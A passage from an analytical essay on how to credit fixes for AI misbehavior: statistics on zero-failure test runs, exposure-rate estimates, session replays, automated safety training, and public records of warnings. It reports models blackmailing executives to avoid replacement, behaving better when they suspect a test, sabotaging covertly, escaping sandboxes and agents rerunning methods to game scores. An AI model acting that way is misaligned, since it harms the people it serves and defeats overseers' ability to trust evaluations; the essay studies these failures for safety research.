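where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence.

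| Runs with no misbehavior | Highest true rate in the interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 400 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% |

A model that misbehaves in 15% of runs has about a 1 in 26 chance of showing no misbehavior in 20 runs. Pooling results across models can hide this. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, ten models showed no covert sabotage in a combined 200 runs, which puts their average rate below about 2%. But with only 20 runs per model, any one of them could have a much higher rate.

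The interval accounts only for random variation between runs. It doesn't allow for mistakes by the AI grader, as Lynch and colleagues point out, and it applies only to the scenario tested. It also assumes that the model would behave the same way outside a test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of suspecting a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. That is well above the 3.7% upper limit implied by zero cases of blackmail in 100 runs, and no number of extra runs under the original conditions would have revealed it.

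### An estimate of the harm averted

With a rate for the unfixed model and a ceiling for the fixed one, it is possible to estimate how many attempts the fix prevented. The missing number is the exposure rate, the share of real sessions that resemble the test scenario closely enough to tempt the model. The expected number of attempts is then

number of sessions × exposure rate × misbehavior rate

Suppose people run 10 million agent sessions and 1 in 100,000 resembles the scenario. That makes 100 risky sessions. The unfixed rate could be 22%, Claude Sonnet 4's average on three honeypot tests, which gives 22 attempts. If the fixed model scored zero in 100 runs, its rate is probably no more than about 4%, which gives at most 4 attempts. The fix has then prevented at least 18. The answer changes enormously with the exposure rate:

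| Exposure rate | Risky sessions | Attempts without the fix | Attempts with the fix, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 220 | 40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 22 | 4 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Uncertainty about the other numbers matters much less. Using 7% for the fixed model, as the Sonnet 4.5 experiment might suggest, cuts the number of prevented attempts in the second row from 18 to 15. Using Claude Opus 4's 96% for the unfixed model instead raises it from 18 to 92. Moving from the second row to the last divides everything by 100.

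The exposure rate also affects how strongly a quiet year counts against the warning. In the second row, an unfixed model would almost certainly make at least one attempt, so a quiet year without a fix would be strong evidence against the warning, provided that people noticed attempts when they happened. In the last row, an unfixed model has about an 80% chance of getting through all 10 million sessions without an attempt, so a quiet year without a fix should lower a 50% belief in the warning only to about 44%.

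The table counts attempts, and not every attempt does harm. An executive might ignore the threat, or a monitor might block the email. If one attempt in ten succeeded, 18 prevented attempts would mean about two prevented harms. The table also applies the 22% rate to every risky session, although the researchers wrote the test scenarios to be extreme. Real sessions that only partly resemble them would presumably produce misbehavior less often.

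### Looking for the exposure rate

No published data seems to measure how often a working agent faces replacement, holds someone's secret and can send messages, all at once. Companies have published other kinds of deployment data, which at least shows what such a measurement would involve.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The company tracked 20 kinds of bad behavior, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Its prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, but even that error is smaller than the hundredfold gap between the second and last rows of the table, so an estimate of this quality could distinguish them if the behavior were common enough to appear in the data. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than 1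 in 200,000 messages, and says a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Those conversations also exclude the places where an agent with access to a company's email would turn up, because Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, coding agents and software that connects to the model directly. OpenAI did replay 120,000 sessions in which its own employees used agents, but a sample that size would contain only about one risky session if 1 in 100,000 were risky, and almost certainly none if the rate were 1 in 10 million.

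OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. None of the real sessions triggered the most serious alert, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. If there were at least 10 million sessions, the Wilson formula puts the rate of the most serious behavior below about 1 in 2.6 million, assuming the monitor catches it. That is reassuring about those coding agents, but the rate depends on both how often they had an opportunity to misbehave and how often they took it. OpenAI had already trained them to behave well, so the rate doesn't show how an unfixed model would behave.

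Developers could count opportunities for misbehavior separately from the misbehavior itself. An agent can face temptation without giving in, so developers could measure the exposure rate just as well from a well-behaved model's logs as from a badly behaved model's. They could search for sessions in which the agent learned that it would be shut down or overruled, had damaging information about the person responsible, and was able to use it. The search would need a clear rule for what counts, because a loose one could easily raise the total a hundredfold.

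The developer could then replay those recent sessions with the old, unfixed model to estimate what would have happened without the fix, in situations that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI does the reverse when it puts a new model into old conversations to predict what will happen. Replaying each risky session 100 times would make up for how few there are.

Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it identified standard benchmarks as tests almost every time.

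Replaying agents is harder than replaying conversations, because an agent's tools have to respond. OpenAI's researchers had another model imitate the tools so that the agent couldn't affect live systems. When the imitating model had access to a copy of the original files and past tool responses, a separate model did little better than chance at telling real sessions from replays. Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply at a time in ordinary chats and found no meaningful gain from replaying more. A single reply might not be enough to detect blackmail, which may take an agent many steps.

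Outsiders can't do most of this work because the conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that often only the company that made a model has the best evidence about its behavior. Its researchers tested a partial substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. That would be accurate enough for this purpose, but there is no obvious public collection of sessions in which agents run companies' email.

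### The costs of keeping a bad model

Storing weights is cheap, and Anthropic calls its promise to do so a small and low-cost step. Keeping models ready to use is expensive, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. A developer could save money by loading an old model only when it is needed for a comparison, but outside researchers would then have to wait.

Running a model that is known to misbehave is risky. Researchers have to give it tools and opportunities to measure what it does, and the developers' disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed that test environments can be connected to the internet by mistake. An old model is probably less capable than a new one and therefore less dangerous, but that would not apply to a current model in which researchers have recreated the failure. Simulated tools, like the ones OpenAI used for its replays, reduce the risk because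 the agent never acts on a real system.

Publishing a scenario lets anyone check the test, but later models may be trained on the published text and recognize the scenario, as they may with the blackmail study. If a newer model scores zero on the original test, researchers can't easily tell whether it has better values or recognizes the test.

Lynch and colleagues published all their transcripts so that other people could check them, but future models may be trained on them. Researchers could publish some scenarios and give the rest to an independent body, which would keep them private and run them for anyone with a reasonable request. People would have to trust that body, but they already have to trust the developer for most of these results.

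### When fixes take days

The blackmail behavior became public in May 2025, and Anthropic released the first models trained against it that autumn. Fixes may soon come much faster. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that reduced several safety failures with little human help. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues went further, working on ten failures that included deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests.

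For each failure, the researchers set five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on a small, openly available model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. In total, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. For all ten failures, the best method reduced the misbehavior on the hidden benchmark, and the improvement held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

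The agents also did better than people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead is luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

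The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 5 a model closer to a real product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on the researchers' alignment score. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

Faster fixes leave less time for anyone to observe a failure in use. Suppose the 10 million sessions in the earlier example take place over a year and 1 in 100,000 is risky. If the fix reaches users after four months, the unfixed model will have made about seven attempts. If it arrives after two days, the expected number is 0.12, and the chance of any attempt is about one in nine. The faster fix is better for users, but it also removes nearly all the real-world evidence that there was anything to fix, so the case that the fix was needed has to rest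 on test results.

Automation could make those results better. Chen and colleagues' agents can't calculate their progress without first measuring the unfixed model, because their score for each benchmark is

(score after the fix − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, has closed 75% of the gap. This calculation uses the score before the fix, so every fix comes with a baseline. Agents that try hundreds of methods will find some that work only by chance, so the scores need checking. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. A developer who wants a fair estimate of e should test the winning fix again on new runs.

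Not all failures will disappear this quickly. The agents need a benchmark to improve on, and Chen and colleagues say that new or rare failures may not have one. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt at a fix is slow. The researchers also didn't test whether their fixes last through extensive later training on other tasks. Common, easily measured failures will probably be fixed quickly, while the rare and serious ones, where people most want to know what would have happened, will remain hard to study.

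Developers may also fix a failure before they release the model. The unfixed version then exists only as a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, like the early Opus 4.8 that Claude Sonnet 5 worked on. Anthropic has promised to preserve released models and those in significant internal use. That promise doesn't cover a checkpoint that nobody used for anything else, so the company could keep it and still delete the only model that had the failure.

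## Recording a warning so that a later fix can be credited to it

When a failure is fixed within days, test results may be the only evidence that it mattered. People who read those results years later will need to know exactly what the warning claimed. The researchers who gave the warning should write that down before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards both critics and defenders can reinterpret it to fit what happened.

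### Before the fix

The record should first state which of the three claims the researchers are making, since they may have good evidence about a scenario and none about harm in use. It should list the conditions that the failure depends on, so that readers can check whether users ever encounter them. It should include predictions, with numbers and dates, of what will happen if nobody changes the training. The researchers should also name a result that would show they had exaggerated. A clean score from the fixed model can't be that result, because a good fix would produce one whether or not they had exaggerated.

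Here is a short example for an invented Model A that blackmails people in a test.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claims | Model A blackmailed an executive in 80 of 100 runs of one scenario. The same training methods will probably produce similar failures in later models. The researchers do not claim that Model A will blackmail its current users. |
| Search | The researchers wrote 40 drafts of the scenario. Model A blackmailed someone in most runs of only the last three. |
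| Conditions | The model can send email without approval, learns that the company will replace it, knows a damaging secret about the person responsible, and has no honest way to object. |
| Prediction if nothing changes | Another 100 runs of Model A will produce about 70 to 90 cases of blackmail. A new model with the same training will misbehave in at least three of ten new scenarios from an outside group. Nobody will report blackmail by Model A in ordinary use within 12 months. |
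| Signs of exaggeration | The new model misbehaves in none of the ten scenarios. Model A's rate drops below 10% when the outside group makes the secret less conspicuous. |
| Materials kept | Model A's weights, the emails, the instructions, the grader and all transcripts. |

In April 2026, David Sacks objected that nobody had seen the behavior in the wild. Anthropic had conceded that its scenario was artificial, but it could have answered him much more briefly with a dated forecast that no cases would appear in ordinary use for a year. With such a forecast on record, the developer also can't later credit a fix for a year without cases, because the forecast predicted that result even without the fix.

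The prediction about the new model is hard to test because the developer will presumably fix the problem first. Testing it requires a baseline model trained without the fix, and the researchers should record whether the developer has agreed to train one. If it hasn't, they should acknowledge that nobody will be able to directly check their claim about training methods.

### After the fix

The developer should report the fix beside the original finding, with the old and new models' rates of misbehavior on the same test and the number of runs behind each rate. It should also say who ran the tests, whether anyone outside the company repeated them, and which relevant tests nobody ran on the fixed model. For blackmail, these might include tests with tasks that last for days, or tests of versions that a customer has trained further.

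Kutasov and colleagues do much of this in their account of the blackmail fix. Outside verification is the weak point, because Anthropic's record includes outside tests only of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the company has since replaced the method it used to train that model not to blackmail.

### Following a finding through system cards

A reader can trace the blackmail finding through Anthropic's documents, with some effort. Anthropic reported the original rate in the Claude 4 card. The Sonnet 4.5 card has a section on blackmail and self-preservation, but by then Anthropic had expanded the set of scenarios, and it left the full results out of the Haiku 4.5 card. In May 2026 Anthropic announced perfect scores, which The Next Web (2026) reported as the company having eliminated the behavior. Anyone who reads only the Claude 4 card and that announcement will miss the change of test and the doubts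 about Haiku.

Later cards mostly compare a model with its immediate predecessor, sometimes on new tests. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on a new set of conversations about elections, and Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 on a new benchmark for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. New tests are sensible because old ones go stale, but if every model does about as well as the previous one, small declines can add up without any single comparison showing them. A card could reveal the total decline by including one fixed reference model, such as Claude Opus 4 for blackmail.

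Cards also refer readers to each other. The Opus 4.8 card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, says that the overall alignment risk is unchanged from two earlier documents, "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview." Readers have to open those documents to learn what changed with Mythos Preview.

Some models were released without a model card to follow. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one and that Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's weeks late. Both models blackmailed at high rates in the 2025 study.

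Anthropic already publishes corrections to its capability scores. For example, a changelog in the Opus 4.6 card lists the old and new values of a web-research score, which fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, and the reason for the change. Anthropic could keep a similar log for each published misalignment finding, adding a line whenever a new model is tested or the test changes.

### What software security keeps after a repair

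Software engineers have kept this kind of record since 1999, when the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system began giving each publicly known security flaw its own identifier. A separate scheme scores the flaw's severity. CVE-2026-26980, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that lets a stranger read the site's database, has a score of 9.1 out of 10. The identifier and score remain on record after the vendor releases a patch, which makes it harder to mistake the repaired program for proof that the flaw never existed.

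The CVE system doesn't show what would have happened without a fix. A score of 9.1 describes how bad an attack could be, and most severe flaws may never be attacked. In the terms used for AI, a CVE entry records something like the scenario claim and leaves the harm claim open.

AI models fit the system badly. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that companies run most consumer models on their own servers, where users can't see which version they are using. Once the company fixes a problem, outsiders can't reproduce it. People also expect a model to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer proves little and a report needs statistics.

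Researchers have proposed several ways to adapt the CVE system to AI. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) uses a thought experiment to explore what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. Cattell and colleagues prefer a parallel system, Common Flaws and Exposures, with an independent panel to settle disputes between the people who report flaws and the companies responsible. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes that a neutral body issue the numbers and that model makers be able to request them for hazards they found themselves. A developer could then request a number on the day it published a blackmail finding and cite it in every later card.

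Existing practice falls far short of this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. They describe AI flaw reporting as "decades behind" software flaw reporting. Their tool accepts every kind of flaw, following a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, and lets a person send one form to many developers and databases. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, which separates demonstrations from incidents.

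The tool stores nothing centrally by default, to protect its users and avoid giving attackers a list of open flaws. A report therefore becomes a lasting public record only if the reporter sends it to a database that publishes it. This default is reasonable for a tool meant to get flaws fixed, but a warning can be credited later only if a record of it still exists after the fix.

### Claude Mythos Preview and "Y2K 2.0"

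In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to companies that maintain critical software through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their products first. Anthropic wrote that over 99% of the flaws it had found had no patch at that point.

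Three days after the launch, the technology writer Anil Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, compared the situation to the Y2K bug because organizations everywhere would have to update their systems at once. This time, he wrote, nobody knows which systems contain the fault or when it will matter. Dash also credited the Y2K repairs with protecting everyone from the worst effects, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

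The warning is hard to judge because it has no date on which people can check it. With Y2K, people could look around on 2 January 2000 and argue about what they saw. Those who give a warning without a date can set one for review themselves. Anthropic partly did this when it pledged to report on Glasswing's progress after 90 days, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*. It published its first figures in May, well within that time.

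Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, Anthropic first publishes only a hash, a short string calculated from the full description. Changing one letter of the description changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backward from the hash to the text. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Under the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), hashes are permanent, withdrawn findings stay on the list marked as withdrawn, and severity ratings from Claude, an outside firm and the software's maintainer appear separately.

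Researchers could seal a misalignment scenario in the same way, publishing the hash on the day of the finding and the text much later, so that new models couldn't learn the scenario from their training data in the meantime. Because entries are permanent, readers could also see if a company sealed a hundred warnings and revealed only the ones that came true. The ledger's weakness for this purpose is that Anthropic (2026) takes the commitment dates from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash. A warning's date matters a great deal, so an outside body should certify it.

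By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argued that the danger had been oversold. The security company could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and attackers were known to have used two of them, including the Ghost flaw.

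That number could be low because the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because private reporting let maintainers hear about them before attackers did. A fair comparison would require knowing what share of similar flaws attackers used when other people had found and privately reported them.

The many unpatched flaws allow another test, since they show what happens without the fix. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* noted in May that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on most of the same hacking benchmarks. If models like these let many people carry out such attacks, attackers should increasingly find flaws on the sealed list for themselves. Anthropic could say now how many such cases it expects by a given date, and the hashes would later prove that it had listed each flaw before the attack.

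Doubts about Mythos Preview began before there were many patches to credit, so, as with the blackmail study, the early critics did not argue from a successful fix. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport argued that an earlier Claude model had already found over 500 serious flaws, and that a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on a security benchmark was steady progress. He also cited an experiment in which small, cheap models found one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. A commenter replied that the experimenters had given those models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints.

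### One company as warner, repairer and judge

Anthropic published the blackmail finding, designed the fix and measured the result. A company that does all three gains from a high starting rate, which makes its research look important, and from a low final rate, which makes its product look safe. Overstating the first or understating the second makes the improvement look larger. This can happen without anyone lying, because researchers choose which scenario to publish and when to stop testing. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a similar claim by Anthropic, that a new model is less inclined than before to break out of isolated test environments.

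Outsiders can reduce the problem by choosing the scenarios, running both models, and judging whether the result meets the researchers' preset test for exaggeration. They might confirm a finding but disagree about its severity, as happened with Glasswing. In the review that The Decoder describes, outside firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. Outside reviewers of a misalignment finding should likewise judge its severity separately from whether it occurred.

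Software maintainers may judge reports even more strictly than the outside firms do. According to VulnCheck, maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and confirmed six as low severity. That service leaves the checking to maintainers, so these figures don't contradict the outside firms' results.

Outsiders can also check the count of fixes. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws in November, but VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed in the ledger. In September it had found a similar gap, with 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. In an earlier post, VulnCheck noticed several flaws whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. Maintainers or other researchers had presumably found those flaws first, so Anthropic's warnings deserve no credit for the fixes. VulnCheck could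 see this because the dates were public. With public dates, outsiders could also see when a developer had already been planning a misalignment fix before the warning.

These checks have limits. Anthropic chose and hired the outside firms, and outside testers usually get only the time and access that the model's developer grants. VulnCheck sells security information and benefits from attention to its findings. But anyone can repeat VulnCheck's count, and Anthropic has itself lowered three published totals after finding duplicates and withdrawing some findings.

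### Publicizing the repair

People often suggest that fewer people would have called Y2K a hoax if the press had covered the repairs as heavily as the feared disaster. The dam and blackout experiments modestly support this, since people judged a successful precaution less harshly when the story explained how it had worked. But the experiments did not measure whether publicity about a repair preserves belief in the original danger.

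Governments ran public campaigns about the Y2K repairs and published their enormous cost. Large sums can impress people, but they can also look like waste, and they don't show that a threat was real, since people can also spend money on protection against an imaginary one. Governments publicized much less about which unrepaired systems had failed when engineers set the clocks forward, although those results were better evidence that the repairs were needed.

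Publicity can also mislead in the other direction. The blackmail fix was widely reported in May 2026, and some of the coverage left readers thinking that the problem was solved. With Project Glasswing, by contrast, the repairs are incomplete and the counts disagree. The trade-press article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's figure of 217, but Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release with the model's help, so the open-source ledger evidently doesn't capture all of the partners' repairs.

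Newport would discount almost any claim by an AI company until outsiders had verified it, and readers who agree with him will also discount a company's account of its repairs. Wider publicity from the company won't do much to persuade them, but a result from an outside group might. Developers can't control how much attention a repair gets, but they can include the old and new rates and a link to the original record in the announcement, so that a reporter who covers the fix can see the warning too.
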